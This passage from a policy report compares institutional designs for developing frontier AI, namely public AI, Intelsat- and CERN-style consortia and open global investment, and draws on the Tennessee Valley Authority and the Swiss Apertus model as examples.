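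A public developer could still be useful without leading the field. It could handle government records too sensitive to give a company, and its engineers could test commercial models. Lockwood's objections are much stronger against a plan to compete with the best models than against a smaller project.

#### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Supporters of public AI often point to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Congress created it in 1933 to control floods and supply cheap electricity to a poor region that private utilities served badly. The federal government owns it, and the president appoints its directors with the Senate's consent. Customers now pay for its power business, which supplies about 10 million people.

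President Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power to be a yardstick for judging what private utilities charged. A public AI developer could provide a similar yardstick by publishing what it spends to train a model or test it thoroughly, which would make it harder for companies to claim that they can't afford a precaution.

The TVA's record on safety and independence is less encouraging. In 2008 a dyke at one of its coal plants failed and released about four million cubic metres of ash. In 2020 Trump dismissed its chairman over a plan to outsource technology jobs, and the TVA dropped the plan. He dismissed three more directors in 2025. Many people would approve of saving the jobs, but a president could use the same power to change how a publicly owned chatbot answers questions about him.

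Dams also last for generations, whereas Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years. A public AI developer would have to ask for another large sum every few years, and each request would give politicians another chance to interfere.

#### Apertus

The Swiss language model Apertus came from a small public project. Universities and a supercomputing centre trained it on a public supercomputer and published its weights, its code and a description of its training data. Outsiders can therefore check how it was made, which no leading commercial developer allows.

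The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and took about six million chip-hours to train. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $18 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on research computing every 13 hours in the first half of 2026. The $18 million covers only one training run and leaves out Swiss salaries and experiments, while Anthropic's figure covers computing for all its research. Apertus was about as good as the open models that companies had released a year earlier.

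Anyone can use or adapt Apertus, including people in countries that contributed nothing. But nobody can withdraw it, so the Swiss approach of open release would be dangerous for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Comparing the four designs

| | Open global investment | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI | Public AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed to set up | Fast, since the companies exist; promises not to seize them may need new laws | About two years if it goes as well as the original | A year or so for a research body; much longer for a sole project, which needs a treaty | Fast for a small model on an existing machine; years for anything near the frontier |
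| Funding | Private investors | Member governments, with some private money | €30–35 billion for three years in the European plan; far more for a sole project | Taxpayers, and perhaps users later |
| Security | Depends on the company and its government; copies abroad add risk | Strong on paper, but many countries must keep the secret | Hard with staff from many countries; matters less for open research | Depends on the agency; nothing to steal if it publishes the weights |
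| Resistance to capture | Weak against founders with extra votes; better against governments | Allies can block major decisions, but the United States makes the rest | Good against any one member, though members may favour their own industries | Weak against the government that appoints its managers |
| Treatment of other countries | Anyone with money can invest, but the host decides who gets the product | Founders have most of the power; others get benefits if they stop frontier training | Full members vote; partial members get limited access | They get little unless the government shares the model |

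Open global investment is a form of private development. Public AI and shared research could also exist alongside private companies, and could make those companies easier to regulate by training engineers who don't depend on them for jobs. Governments could combine these approaches with share ownership. For example, a public fund could buy shares for people who can't afford any.

The version of the CERN proposal with a single frontier developer and the 2026 version of the Intelsat proposal would both replace private frontier projects. Companies could still work for the shared projects as contractors or sell products based on their models, but they would no longer decide what to train. A consortium that did not ban outside training could coexist with private companies, but it would add another competitor to the race.
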